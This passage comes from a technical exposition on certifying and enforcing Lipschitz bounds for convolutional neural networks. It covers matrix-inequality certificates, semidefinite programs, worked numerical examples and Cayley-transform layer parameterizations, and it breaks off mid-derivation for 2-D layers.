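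The storage has no term that mixes $x_1$ and $x_2$ because the two states pass from a pixel to different neighbours, so a mixed term would have nothing to cancel against. This restriction weakens the test, which is only sufficient in two dimensions, as Pauli and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper on general architectures. For a linear convolution over a time series, the test is exact, because a suitable $P$ exists whenever the layer is dissipative.

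### Replacing the activation by a quadratic condition

A linear matrix inequality can handle only quadratic expressions, and an activation function is not quadratic. Let $v=C\Delta x+D\Delta u$ be the difference just before the activation and $\Delta y$ the difference just after it. In channel $j$, the slope restriction says that $\Delta y_j=m_jv_j$ for some $m_j$ between 0 and 1, so

$$\Delta y_j(v_j-\Delta y_j)=m_j(1-m_j)v_j^2\ge0.$$

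Multiplying by $2\lambda_j$ for any positive $\lambda_j$ and adding over the channels gives the slope condition

$$2\,\Delta y^\top\Lambda(v-\Delta y)\ge0,\qquad\Lambda=\mathrm{diag}(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_c).$$

The certificate uses no other information about the activation, so the same certificate covers every slope-restricted function, including ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and ELU, and even a different one in each channel. The solver chooses the numbers $\lambda_j$.

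The multiplier $\Lambda$ has to be diagonal. Pauli and colleagues note in their 2022 paper on time series that the published version of LipSDP wrongly allowed full matrices. Two ReLU neurons give a counterexample if $\Lambda$ has an off-diagonal entry $\lambda_{12}\neq0$. Let the first neuron be active and its input change by 1, so its output also changes by 1. Let the second stay inactive while its input changes by $\pm1$, so its output does not change. Then $\Delta y=(1,0)$ and $v-\Delta y=(0,\pm1)$, so $\Delta y^\top\Lambda(v-\Delta y)=\pm\lambda_{12}$. This is negative for one of the two signs, which violates the condition.

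### The inequality for one layer

A convolution with its activation is dissipative if $V(\Delta x)+s(\Delta u,\Delta y)-V(A\Delta x+B\Delta u)$ is nonnegative for all differences that can occur. It is enough to prove more, namely that

$$V(\Delta x)+s(\Delta u,\Delta y)-V(A\Delta x+B\Delta u)-2\Delta y^\top\Lambda(C\Delta x+D\Delta u-\Delta y)\ge0$$

for all vectors $\Delta x$, $\Delta u$ and $\Delta y$ whatsoever. For differences that do occur, the last term subtracts something nonnegative, and the original inequality follows. The left side is now a quadratic form in three free vectors. Collecting its coefficients gives the layer's LMI:

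$$\begin{bmatrix}P-A^\top PA&-A^\top PB&-C^\top\Lambda\\-B^\top PA&X_--B^\top PB&-D^\top\Lambda\\-\Lambda C&-\Lambda D&2\Lambda-X\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

For an image, the only change is that $P$ is block-diagonal with blocks $P_1$ and $P_2$. The weights of a trained network are fixed, so the unknowns $P$, $\Lambda$, $X$ and $X_-$ appear only linearly. The proof uses no special structure of $A$ and $B$, so the same matrix also certifies the state-space layers of newer sequence models.

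For a 3×3 kernel with 64 input and 64 output channels, the matrix has $256+64+64=384$ rows regardless of image size. The layer adds 18,656 unknowns: 16,512 in $P_1$ and $P_2$, 64 in $\Lambda$ and 2,080 in $X$.

A fully connected layer with weight matrix $W$ has no state. Only $D=W$ remains, and the LMI shrinks to

$$\begin{bmatrix}X_-&-W^\top\Lambda\\-\Lambda W&2\Lambda-X\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

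The last layer of a classifier usually has no activation, so its condition is simply $X_--W^\top XW\succeq0$.

Comparing these two conditions gives the price of an activation. If $2\Lambda-X$ is positive definite, a Schur complement turns the LMI with activation into $X_-\succeq W^\top\hat XW$, where

$$\hat X=\Lambda(2\Lambda-X)^{-1}\Lambda=X+(\Lambda-X)(2\Lambda-X)^{-1}(\Lambda-X).$$

The second form follows by algebra, and its last term is never negative. That term is zero only when $\Lambda=X$, which requires $X$ to be diagonal. An activation therefore adds no penalty when the gain matrix behind it is diagonal. With a full gain matrix there is some penalty, which the solver balances against the benefit of tracking directions.

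### From layers to the network

Number the layers from 1 to $l$, let $u_k$ be the input of layer $k$, and write $\|\Delta\|_X^2$ for the sum of $\Delta[i]^\top X\Delta[i]$ over all positions. The output of one layer is the input of the next, and both layers use the same gain matrix there. Adding up the dissipativity of all layers therefore gives

$$\big(\|\Delta u_1\|_{X_0}^2-\|\Delta u_2\|_{X_1}^2\big)+\big(\|\Delta u_2\|_{X_1}^2-\|\Delta u_3\|_{X_2}^2\big)+\dots+\big(\|\Delta u_l\|_{X_{l-1}}^2-\|\Delta y_l\|_{X_l}^2\big)\ge0,$$

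in which everything but the first and the last term cancels. With $X_0=\rho^2I$ and $X_l=I$, what is left is $\|\Delta y_l\|^2\le\rho^2\|\Delta u_1\|^2$. Pauli and colleagues also allow other matrices at the two ends in the LipKernel paper, for instance to give more weight to input disturbances that a user expects or to classes that matter more.

The best bound of this kind is the solution of the semidefinite program

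$$\begin{aligned}\min\;\;&\rho^2\quad\text{over }\rho^2,\;X_1,\dots,X_{l-1},\;\Lambda_k,\;P_k\\\text{subject to}\;\;&\text{the LMI of layer }k\text{ with }X_-=X_{k-1}\text{ and }X=X_k,\quad k=1,\dots,l,\\&X_0=\rho^2I,\qquad X_l=I.\end{aligned}$$

The objective is $\rho^2$ because the constraints are linear in $\rho^2$ but not in $\rho$.

The chain, read backwards from the output, shows that if two signals differ by $h$ at the output of layer $k$, the network's outputs differ by at most $\|h\|_{X_k}$, where $X_k$ is that layer's gain matrix. The 2024 paper, which calls its method GLipSDP, uses dynamic programming to derive the SDP from this view. The derivation starts at the last layer and works backwards, finding how much a given difference at each layer can still change the output. An exact calculation would give the Lipschitz constant itself, but the SDP searches only among quadratic functions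 and uses the same matrix at every position inside the convolutional part.

The 2022 paper began with a more general supply rate that also contained products of input and output differences, then set those products to zero to reduce the number of unknowns. Pauli and colleagues later proved that, for fully connected networks, neither this nor splitting the network into layers loosens the bound. Whenever LipSDP's single large LMI certifies a bound, gain matrices exist that certify the same bound layer by layer. The proof removes one layer at a time from the large matrix with a Schur complement, and what remains after each removal gives the next gain matrix. Gramlich and colleagues had likewise put all convolutions into one LMI, and GLipSDP gave the same bounds in the experiments that compared the two.

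### A filter with two entries

The smallest convolution with memory has one channel, $K[0]=a$ and $K[1]=b$. Its state is the previous input, so $A=0$, $B=1$, $C=b$ and $D=a$. Without an activation and with $X_-=\rho^2$ and $X=1$, the condition is

$$\begin{bmatrix}P-b^2&-ab\\-ab&\rho^2-P-a^2\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

Both diagonal entries must be nonnegative, and so must the determinant. With $p=P-b^2>0$, the determinant condition reads

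$$\rho^2\ge a^2+b^2+p+\frac{a^2b^2}{p}.$$

The right side is smallest at $p=|ab|$, or $P=b^2+|ab|$, where it equals $(|a|+|b|)^2$, so the smallest certified bound is $|a|+|b|$. Any other $P$ above $b^2$ gives a valid but larger bound. For $a=3$ and $b=-1$, the best choice $P=4$ gives $\rho=4$, while $P=2$ gives $\rho=\sqrt{20}\approx4.47$.

The bound of 4 is the best possible number that holds for signals of every length. The input $1,-1,1,-1,\dots$ shows why. With $P=4$ and $\rho^2=16$, its energy account is:

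| Step | Stored before | Energy in | Output | Energy out | Stored after | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 16 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Each later one | 4 | 16 | ±4 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| After the input ends | 4 | 0 | ±1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Only the first and last steps lose energy. An input of $N$ samples has squared norm $N$ and its output has squared norm $16N-6$, so the ratio of the norms approaches 4 as the signal gets longer. The bound is slightly loose for short signals because a state-space certificate does not depend on signal length. For four samples, the exact constant is 3.85.

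Adding a ReLU behind this filter changes nothing. $X$ is a single number and therefore diagonal, and $\Lambda=X=1$ makes the activation free.

### The tanh network, certified

The cosine network from the LipKernel paper has the weight matrices $W_1=(-1,-1)^\top$ and $W_2=(-1,\;1)$ and a product bound of 2. The last layer requires $X-W_2^\top W_2\succeq0$, and the smallest matrix that satisfies this is

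$$X=W_2^\top W_2=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

With $\Lambda=I$, the LMI of the first layer becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix}\rho^2&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

At $\rho=1$ every entry of the matrix is 1, so the quadratic form is $(\Delta x+h_1+h_2)^2$, where $\Delta x$ is the change in the input and $h=(h_1,h_2)$ is the change in the two tanh outputs. The form is never negative, so the matrix is positive semidefinite and the network is certified 1-Lipschitz.

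No other choice of $\Lambda$ and $X$ gives a smaller bound. For $\Lambda=\mathrm{diag}(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)$ and the same $X$, the smallest feasible $\rho^2$ is $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/2$, and $2\Lambda-X\succeq0$ forces $\lambda_1+\lambda_2\ge2$. A larger $X$ only makes the first layer's LMI harder to satisfy. The bound exceeds the true constant, which is about 0.93, because the slope condition allows one tanh to have slope 1 while the other has slope 0. With biases of $1$ and $-1$, the two slopes never take exactly these values together.

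This $X$ has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so it is only positive semidefinite, while the theory requires a positive definite matrix. Adding $\delta I$ for a small $\delta>0$ makes it positive definite, and the best bound is then $1+\delta/2$. A solver that requires definite matrices can therefore get as close to 1 as its tolerance allows.

### Why an ellipsoid beats a ball

A product bound uses only the maximum length of the change in the hidden layer. An input change of size 1 changes the two tanh outputs by a vector $h$ of length at most $\sqrt2$, so $h$ lies in a disc of radius $\sqrt2$. Within that disc, $h=(1,-1)$ changes the second layer's output the most, by 2.

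The network cannot reach $(1,-1)$. The first layer pushes both neurons in the same direction and no activation function has a negative slope, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ never have opposite signs, and the output changes by at most 1. At $(1,1)$, which has the same length as $(1,-1)$, the second layer cancels the change completely.

The gain matrix can express this because $h^\top Xh=(h_1-h_2)^2$. The set where $h^\top Xh\le 1$ is a strip around the diagonal, which is an ellipse stretched without limit along $(1,1)$. The strip excludes $(1,-1)$. It contains arbitrarily long vectors along the diagonal, but these are harmless because the second layer ignores that direction.

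Passing a ball instead means restricting $X$ to a multiple of the identity, $X=\xi I$. The condition for the last layer is then $\xi\ge2$ and the condition for the first is $\rho^2\ge2\xi$, so the smallest bound is $\rho=2$, the same as the product bound. A general diagonal $X$, which describes ellipses aligned with the axes, also gives 2 here. The improvement comes entirely from the off-diagonal entries of $X$, so it would disappear with a maximum pooling layer, which requires a diagonal gain matrix in front of it.

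Pauli and colleagues draw the same comparison for a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. The ellipse certifies a Lipschitz bound of 1, and the circle a bound of almost 2.

### Running the program on a trained network

For a network of convolutional and fully connected layers, the procedure is as follows.

1. Group each linear layer with the activation behind it and check the slope restriction. Functions that dip before they rise, such as GELU, fail it. GroupSort, which sorts channels within small groups, is not a function of single channels, but GLipSDP has a separate condition for it. Residual layers, which add their input to their output, also need their own LMI, and the derivation is the same.

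2. Build $(A,B,C,D)$ for each convolution. With a stride of 2 in both directions, $X_-$ becomes a block-diagonal matrix with four copies of the previous layer's gain matrix, one for each pixel of a patch.

3. Divide each kernel or weight matrix by a rough estimate $c_k$ of its norm.

4. Set up one LMI per layer, with neighbouring layers sharing the same variable $X_k$. Where the network flattens an image into a vector, the next layer sees one copy of $X_k$ for each position.

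5. Minimise $\rho^2$, take the square root and multiply by all the $c_k$. Pauli and colleagues have published Matlab code for GLipSDP that uses the modelling toolbox YALMIP and the solver Mosek.

6. Compute the smallest eigenvalue of every constraint matrix from the returned numbers. Then compare the bound with the largest ratio of output change to input change found by trying pairs of inputs. A ratio above the bound proves a mistake in the setup.

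The scaling in the third step prevents the most common numerical problem. $X_k$ bounds the squared amplification of all later layers, so its entries can grow very large towards the input. Ten layers that each amplify by a factor of 10 can push $\rho^2$ to $10^{20}$, while the output weight is 1 and double-precision numbers carry only about 16 digits. The solver then stops with a warning about numerical problems, or returns matrices whose eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude. Dividing a layer by $c_k$ divides the optimal $\rho$ by exactly $c_k$, because the slope condition holds at any scale. Training with weight decay, as was done for the GLipSDP test networks, avoids the problem by keeping the weights and the Lipschitz constants low.

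If the solver reports that no solution exists although $\rho^2$ is free, the setup almost certainly contains an error, because the program always has a solution for a chain of these layers. Working backwards from the output, one can choose $\Lambda$ as a large multiple of the identity, then a $P$ that fits, then a large enough $X_-$. A suitable $P$ exists because a convolution's memory empties after finitely many steps. The usual causes of the error are a flipped kernel dimension, a wrong sign, or gain matrices that two layers should share but don't. A flipped kernel of the right size is worse, because the program then runs normally and certifies a different network.

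If the user instead fixes $\rho$ and checks only whether the SDP is feasible, infeasibility does not show that the network violates the bound. The tanh network satisfies a bound of 0.95, but the SDP for $\rho=0.95$ is infeasible because 1 is the smallest bound that this kind of certificate can prove.

Even when the solver runs without problems, at least one constraint matrix is singular at the optimum, since otherwise $\rho^2$ could shrink further. Rounding may turn its zero eigenvalue into something like $-10^{-9}$, and the computed solution then doesn't strictly prove the bound. Accepting a slightly larger bound fixes this. In the tanh example, $\rho^2=1.02$, $\Lambda=1.01\,I$ and $X=W_2^\top W_2+0.01\,I$ satisfy both LMIs with smallest eigenvalues of about 0.003 and 0.01, far above any rounding error, and the bound rises only from 1 to 1.01. In a fully connected network, the product of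 the spectral norms also provides a simple upper check. Setting every $X_k$ and $\Lambda_k$ to suitable multiples of the identity reproduces that product, so a larger result means that the solver stopped too early.

For large networks the solver may run out of memory. Merging layers into one larger LMI, or splitting them again, changes the solving time but not the bound, so several groupings are worth trying. If none fits in memory, the remaining option is to cut the network into parts, certify each part separately and multiply the resulting bounds. The product is a valid but looser bound, because the gain matrix is reset to a multiple of the identity at every cut. Cutting the tanh network between its two layers gives the bound of 2 again.

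## Building a 1-D layer that always satisfies the inequality

A semidefinite program can certify a Lipschitz bound for a trained network, but a bound of 200 is of little use. To reach a chosen bound $\rho$, the weights must satisfy the layer inequalities when training ends, and ordinary gradient descent does not enforce them. The first methods to do so added them to training as constraints.

### What constraints cost

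*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) keeps two copies of the weights. Gradient descent fits one copy to the data, a semidefinite program (SDP) computes a second copy that satisfies the matrix inequality, and a penalty discourages differences between the two. This method, known as ADMM, solves an SDP in every iteration, and solving time grows roughly with the cube of the number of unknowns.

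The constraint lowered the Lipschitz bound with little loss of accuracy, but it made training much slower. On handwritten digits, a constrained network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons took 2,566 seconds to train, against 56 for the same network without the constraint. The constrained network reached 96.45% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound of 8.7, while the plain network reached 96.65% with a bound of 96.6. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, gave a similar bound of 9.5, but accuracy fell to 90.6%.

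*Neural network training under semidefinite constraints* (Pauli, Funcke and colleagues, 2022) replaces the SDP with a barrier function by subtracting a small multiple of $\log\det M$ from the training loss, where $M$ is the constraint matrix. The loss then grows without limit as $M$ approaches singularity, which keeps the weights inside the allowed set. Each gradient step requires a Cholesky factorisation, which writes $M$ as a triangular matrix times its own transpose. The factorisation fails if $M$ is not positive definite, so it also detects steps that leave the allowed set. Training has to start from weights that satisfy the constraint and take small enough steps.

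| Task | Method | Training time, relative to no constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Toy problem, two layers of 10 neurons | Projection after every step | 7.35 |
| | ADMM | 78.7 |
| | Barrier | 1.15 to 1.30 |
| Digits, 14×14 pixels | ADMM | 104 |
| | Barrier | 1.74 |

The barrier takes little computation for small networks, but $M$ has a row for every neuron, so its size becomes a problem as networks grow. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, say that projections and barriers become a major bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons. The barrier paper unrolled its convolutions into fully connected layers, and the 64-channel example has 65,536 outputs, far more than that.

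A direct parameterization avoids the constraint altogether. Wang and Manchester define it as a differentiable map from all of $\mathbb R^N$ to the network's weights, chosen so that every point gives weights that satisfy the inequality. For example, a number can be kept positive by writing it as $e^t$ and training $t$. An ordinary optimiser can change the $N$ free parameters in any way, with no feasibility check or special starting point. The layer inequality needs a less obvious formula than $e^t$, based mainly on the Cayley transform.

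### The Cayley transform

Take any square matrix $Y$ with $n$ rows and any matrix $Z$ with $n$ columns, and set

$$M=Y-Y^\top+Z^\top Z,\qquad U=(I+M)^{-1}(I-M),\qquad V=2Z(I+M)^{-1}.$$

Then $U^\top U+V^\top V=I$, so the matrix with $U$ above $V$ has orthonormal columns. (From here on, $V$ is this matrix and no longer a storage function.)

The inverse always exists. For any real vector $x\neq0$, the skew-symmetric part $Y-Y^\top$ contributes nothing to $x^\top Mx$, so

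$$x^\top(I+M)x=\|x\|^2+\|Zx\|^2>0,$$

and $(I+M)x$ cannot be zero.

The orthonormality takes one line of algebra. Since $I-M$ commutes with $(I+M)^{-1}$, the claim is equivalent to

$$(I-M)^\top(I-M)+4Z^\top Z=(I+M)^\top(I+M).$$

The two quadratic products differ by $2(M+M^\top)$, which equals $4Z^\top Z$ because the skew-symmetric part cancels.

With $n=1$ and a single number $z$, the formulas become $U=(1-z^2)/(1+z^2)$ and $V=2z/(1+z^2)$, a familiar rational parametrization of the unit circle that reaches every point except $(-1,0)$. In general, the transform misses exactly those matrices for which $U$ has an eigenvalue of $-1$.

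### The fully connected layer

For a fully connected layer with activation, the inequality from the previous section is

$$\begin{bmatrix}X_-&-W^\top\Lambda\\-\Lambda W&2\Lambda-X\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

Write the incoming gain matrix as $X_-=L_-^\top L_-$. A Schur complement turns the condition into

$$2\Lambda-X-\Lambda WX_-^{-1}W^\top\Lambda\succeq0.$$

Write $\Lambda=\Gamma^2$ with a diagonal matrix $\Gamma$, and multiply by $\Gamma^{-1}/\sqrt2$ from both sides:

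$$I-\tfrac12\Gamma^{-1}X\Gamma^{-1}-\tfrac12\Gamma WX_-^{-1}W^\top\Gamma\succeq0.$$

Both subtracted terms are squares. If $X=L^\top L$, they equal $U^\top U$ and $V^\top V$ for

$$U=\tfrac1{\sqrt2}L\Gamma^{-1},\qquad V^\top=\tfrac1{\sqrt2}\Gamma WL_-^{-1}.$$

The Cayley transform supplies matrices with $U^\top U+V^\top V=I$, so the inequality holds with equality. Solving for the weights and the outgoing gain gives

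$$W=\sqrt2\,\Gamma^{-1}V^\top L_-,\qquad L=\sqrt2\,U\Gamma.$$

The free parameters are $Y$, $Z$, the diagonal of $\Gamma$ and the bias. Requiring equality loses nothing, because any slack in the inequality can be absorbed into a larger $X$, which only makes the next layer's condition easier to meet.

The next layer needs an invertible $X$, so neither $\Gamma$ nor $U$ may be singular. Writing the diagonal entries of $\Gamma$ as exponentials keeps it invertible. $U$ is singular only in exceptional cases, such as $|z|=1$ in the scalar example, but close to such a point the layer passes almost no gain on to the next. Wang and Manchester also rescale $Y$ and $Z$ during training, setting each to a fixed norm and multiplying it by a learned factor, because $M$ is linear in $Y$ and quadratic in $Z$.

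### The convolution

A one-dimensional convolution has the same inequality with a larger top left block. Collect the kernel in one matrix,

$$\widehat C=\begin{bmatrix}C&D\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}K[r]&\cdots&K[1]&K[0]\end{bmatrix},$$

and the layer inequality reads

$$\begin{bmatrix}F&-\widehat C^\top\Lambda\\-\Lambda\widehat C&2\Lambda-X\end{bmatrix}\succeq0,\qquad F=\begin{bmatrix}P-A^\top PA&-A^\top PB\\-B^\top PA&X_--B^\top PB\end{bmatrix}.$$

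This is the fully connected condition with $F$ in place of $X_-$ and $\widehat C$ in place of $W$. If $F$ is positive definite and $F=L_F^\top L_F$, the same derivation gives $\widehat C=\sqrt2\,\Gamma^{-1}V^\top L_F$.

So the only new problem is to find a $P$ for which $F\succ0$, again by a formula that works for every choice of free numbers. Pauli and colleagues solved it in their 2023 paper on one-dimensional layers. Two Schur complements turn $F\succ0$ into a condition on the inverse $T=P^{-1}$:

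$$T-ATA^\top-BX_-^{-1}B^\top\succ0.$$

A strict inequality can be replaced by an equation with a positive definite right-hand side. Take any square matrix $H$ of the same size as the state and a small $\varepsilon>0$, and require

$$T-ATA^\top=Q,\qquad Q=BX_-^{-1}B^\top+H^\top H+\varepsilon I.$$

This is a Lyapunov equation, a standard object in control theory, and for a stable system its solution is the infinite sum of $A^kQ(A^\top)^k$. Here the sum stops, because every entry has dropped out of the shift register after $r$ steps, so $A^r=0$. (A matrix with a vanishing power is called nilpotent.) Hence

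$$T=\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}A^kQ(A^\top)^k.$$

Substituting this back cancels all terms except $Q-A^rQ(A^\top)^r$, which equals $Q$. The LipKernel paper writes the upper limit of the sum as $n-c_{\text{in}}$, where $n$ is the number of states. This is correct, but with several channels most of the terms are zero. For example, 64 channels and $r=2$ give 65 terms, only two of which are nonzero.

With $H=0$ and $\varepsilon=0$, $T$ is the controllability Gramian of the layer, which measures how strongly the weighted inputs can drive each part of the state. The full procedure for one layer is as follows.

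1. Take $X_-=L_-^\top L_-$ from the previous layer. The first layer uses $L_-=\rho I$.
2. Form $Q$ from $X_-$ and the free matrix $H$, add up the $r$ terms of $T$, and invert to get $P$.
3. Form $F$ and its Cholesky factor $L_F$.
4. Compute $U$ and $V$ from free matrices $Y$ and $Z$ by the Cayley transform. For a convolution, $Z$ has $(r+1)c_{\text{in}}$ rows and $c_{\text{out}}$ columns.
5. Read off the kernel from $\widehat C=\sqrt2\,\Gamma^{-1}V^\top L_F$.
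6. Hand $L=\sqrt2\,U\Gamma$ to the next layer, whose incoming gain matrix is $X=L^\top L$.

Software differentiates through all these steps, so training updates $Y$, $Z$, $H$, $\Gamma$ and the bias. After training, only the kernel and the bias are kept. (A layer followed by maximum pooling needs a variant of the last steps that keeps $X$ diagonal.)

The derivation needs $F=L_F^\top L_F$ with $L_F$ upper triangular, but common libraries return a lower triangular $L$ with $F=LL^\top$ by default. Using $L$ without transposing it gives a kernel of the right shape but no valid certificate.

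### What the free matrix H does

The role of $H$ becomes clearer with one channel, $r=2$, $X_-=1$ and $\varepsilon$ near 0. For $H=I$,

$$Q=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix},\quad T=\begin{bmatrix}3&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix},\quad P=\begin{bmatrix}1/3&0\\0&1/2\end{bmatrix},\quad F=\begin{bmatrix}1/3&0&0\\0&1/6&0\\0&0&1/2\end{bmatrix}.$$

The diagonal of $F$ adds up to 1, the energy that a unit input brings into the layer. Half of this energy is available to $K[0]$ when the input arrives, a sixth to $K[1]$ one step later, and the last third to $K[2]$. A different $H$ divides the energy differently. If $H=0$, all of it goes to the oldest position, so $F$ has a single nonzero entry and every kernel weight except $K[2]$ must be zero. The Gramian alone is therefore not enough. A non-diagonal $H$ can also couple the positions.

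### A kernel computed by hand

The smallest complete case has one channel and a kernel with two entries, so $r=1$, $A=0$ and $B=1$. We choose $\rho=1$, $H=1$, $\varepsilon$ near 0, $Y=0$, $Z=(0.5,\,0.5)^\top$ and $\Gamma=1$.

The sum for $T$ has one term, $T=1+1=2$, so $P=1/2$. Then

$$F=\begin{bmatrix}1/2&0\\0&1/2\end{bmatrix},\qquad L_F=\tfrac1{\sqrt2}I.$$

The Cayley transform starts from $M=0.25+0.25=0.5$ and returns

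$$U=\frac{1-0.5}{1+0.5}=\frac13,\qquad V=\frac{2}{1.5}\begin{bmatrix}0.5\\0.5\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}2/3\\2/3\end{bmatrix}.$$

The squares add up to $1/9+8/9=1$, as they should. The kernel is $\widehat C=\sqrt2\,V^\top L_F=(2/3,\,2/3)$, so $K[0]=K[1]=2/3$. The outgoing gain is $L=\sqrt2/3$, or $X=2/9$.

The certificate is $X\|\Delta y\|^2\le\|\Delta u\|^2$, which bounds the layer's amplification by $1/\sqrt X=\sqrt{4.5}\approx2.12$. The smallest valid bound is $4/3$, the sum of the two kernel entries, and a ReLU layer's amplification approaches it on a long, constant positive signal. The layer satisfies the inequality, but its certified bound is 59% too large.

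The loss comes from $\Lambda$. With this kernel and this $F$, the largest gain that the inequality permits for a given $\Lambda$ is

$$X=2\Lambda-\Lambda^2\,\widehat CF^{-1}\widehat C^\top=2\Lambda-\tfrac{16}9\Lambda^2.$$

At $\Lambda=1$ this is $2/9$. The maximum is at $\Lambda=9/16$, where $X$ is also $9/16$ and the certified amplification is exactly $4/3$. This agrees with the earlier result that an activation does not loosen the bound when $\Lambda=X$.

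The slack restricts the next layer. If that layer is a single linear weight $w$, then $w$ must satisfy $w^2\le X$. With $X=2/9$, $w$ can be at most 0.47, so the finished network amplifies by at most $0.47\cdot4/3\approx0.63$, although the user allowed 1. With $X=9/16$, $w$ can be 0.75 and the network can reach the full bound.

Training can remove this slack. The formula also gives the same kernel for $\Gamma=3/4$ and $Z\approx(0.293,\,0.293)^\top$, with $X=9/16$. It does not favour these values, so the optimiser moves towards them only if a larger weight later in the network would reduce the training loss, and it has to change $\Gamma$ and $Z$ together to keep the kernel fixed. A semidefinite program run on the finished network optimises over $\Lambda$ and would return 0.63, which shows the user how much of the budget went unused. With many channels there is no rule as simple as $\Lambda=X$,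 since the best gain matrix need not be diagonal.

### Which layers the formula can reach

A parameterization is complete if some choice of its free parameters produces every network that satisfies the inequality. Wang and Manchester proved that a fully connected network satisfies the LipSDP inequality for a bound $\rho$ if and only if their formula can produce its weights. The layer derived above is the same formula in different notation. Their proof runs the construction backwards. It computes $V$ from the given weights, takes $U$ as a square root of $I-V^\top V$, and multiplies $U$ by an orthogonal matrix that removes any eigenvalue of $-1$ without changing $X$. Completeness is relative to the SDP bound, so the formula cannot produce a network whose true Lipschitz constant is below $\rho$ but whose SDP bound is above it.

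Neither the 2023 paper nor the LipKernel paper states such a theorem for convolutions. In one dimension, much of the argument seems to work in reverse. If a layer has $F\succ0$, the difference $T-ATA^\top-BX_-^{-1}B^\top$ is positive definite, and $H$ can be a square root of that difference minus $\varepsilon I$. The Cayley part works as before. The formula would then miss only a thin set of layers where the difference is smaller than $\varepsilon I$. This sketch is plausible, but it would still have to be written out as a proof for a whole network.

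*LipSSM* (Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an equivalence. It extends the one-dimensional layer to general state-space models, in which $A$ and $B$ are learned too, so the effect of past inputs on the state fades but never fully disappears. Its lemma states that the layer inequality holds if and only if $2\Lambda-X\succeq0$ and a rescaled version of the block matrix of $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ has norm at most 1. This does not settle the case of convolutions, where $A$ and $B$ must be exact shifts. The paper's formula also covers less than the lemma, because it only generates gain matrices with $X\preceq\Lambda$, while the inequality allows $X$ up to $2\Lambda$. For the weights of the cosine network from the previous section, this restriction raises the smallest bound that can be certified from 1 to $\sqrt2$.

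### Heartbeats, and a system with a longer memory

Pauli and colleagues tested their 2023 construction on electrocardiograms from the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database. They used the preprocessed data from *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models* (2020), in which a small one-dimensional network sorts heartbeats into five classes. They compared a plain network, an L2-regularised one and networks built with the formula, and reported each network's test accuracy and two bounds on its Lipschitz constant, which measures its sensitivity. The certified upper bound comes from their 2022 semidefinite program for time series, and the empirical lower bound comes from amplification found on actual inputs.

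The bounded networks were more robust than the other two. Their upper bound cannot exceed the chosen $\rho$, because the matrices used to build the layers are a feasible solution of the program. Nothing fixes the bound in advance for the other two networks, and L2 regularisation lowers it only indirectly.

Yoshino and colleagues provide a harder test of the 1-D layer, in which the output depends on the whole past:

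$$x_t=\alpha x_{t-1}+u_t,\qquad y_t=\tanh(x_t).$$

The closer $\alpha$ is to 1, the longer the system's memory. Two-layer networks with one channel were trained on 5,000 random sequences of 100 steps. All had a Lipschitz bound of 10, which is large enough for every $\alpha$ tested. The errors are normalised mean squared errors.

| $\alpha$ | Bound needed | 3 kernel entries | 7 entries | 11 entries | LipSSM, 2 states |
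|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.267 | 0.129 | 0.309 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.295 | 0.175 | 0.365 | 0.0006 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.703 | 0.430 | 0.554 | 0.0031 |

At $\alpha=0.9$, part of the gap is unavoidable because the kernels are too short to capture the system's full response. Two layers with 11 kernel entries each cover 21 steps, which carry about 89% of the total response, and smaller kernels capture much less. Kernel length doesn't explain the gap at $\alpha=0.1$, where the response is 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on. Three kernel entries already capture 99.9% of it, yet the error is hundreds of times that of LipSSM.

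The kernels with 11 entries also did worse than those with 7 at every $\alpha$, although a longer kernel can imitate a shorter one by setting the extra weights close to zero. This suggests a problem with training more than a limit on what the layer can represent. The free matrix $H$ may contribute, since its size grows with the square of $r$. In the networks with 11-entry kernels, the two $H$ matrices account for 200 of the 230 trained parameters, while the two finished kernels have 22 weights in total. The trained convolutional networks also had measured Lipschitz constants between 0.7 and 1.8, far below the allowed 10. Slack like that in the hand-computed kernel could be one cause, but the experiment does not separate it from others.

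The convolutions were much faster, taking about 10 minutes to train and around 0.4 milliseconds per evaluation, compared with 100 minutes and 4 to 6 milliseconds for LipSSM. Yoshino and colleagues interpret the comparison as a trade-off between expressiveness and computation.

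## Building a 2-D layer that always satisfies the inequality

The one-dimensional recipe computes the storage matrix $P$ first and the kernel last. This order works because $A$ and $B$ are fixed shifts and all the weights are in $C$ and $D$. In the Roesser model of an image layer, most of the weights are in $A_{12}$ and $B_1$, so $P$ depends on them. $P$ must also be block-diagonal, with one block per direction.

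In LipKernel, Pauli and colleagues therefore train kernel rows 1 to $r_1$ without restriction, use a formula to find a $P$ that fits them, and obtain row 0 from a Cayley transform.

### Why the sum for time series fails

With $T=P^{-1}$, the matrix $F$ in the upper left of the layer inequality is positive definite exactly when

$$T-ATA^\top-BX_-^{-1}B^\top\succ0.$$

For a time series, a short sum solves this. The same sum is also finite for an image, because $A$ is again nilpotent. But the resulting $T$ usually has nonzero blocks that couple $x_1$ to $x_2$, and the energy balance for images requires those blocks to be zero.

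A 2×2 kernel with one channel is enough to see the problem. Write $a=K[1,1]$ and $b=K[1,0]$, so that

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}0&a\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{bmatrix}b\\1\end{bmatrix}.$$

With $X_-=1$ and $H=0$, the sum gives a $T$ with $b$ in both off-diagonal positions. Setting these two entries to zero changes the left side of the condition to

$$\begin{bmatrix}\varepsilon&-b\\-b&\varepsilon\end{bmatrix},$$

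which is not positive definite unless $|b|<\varepsilon$.

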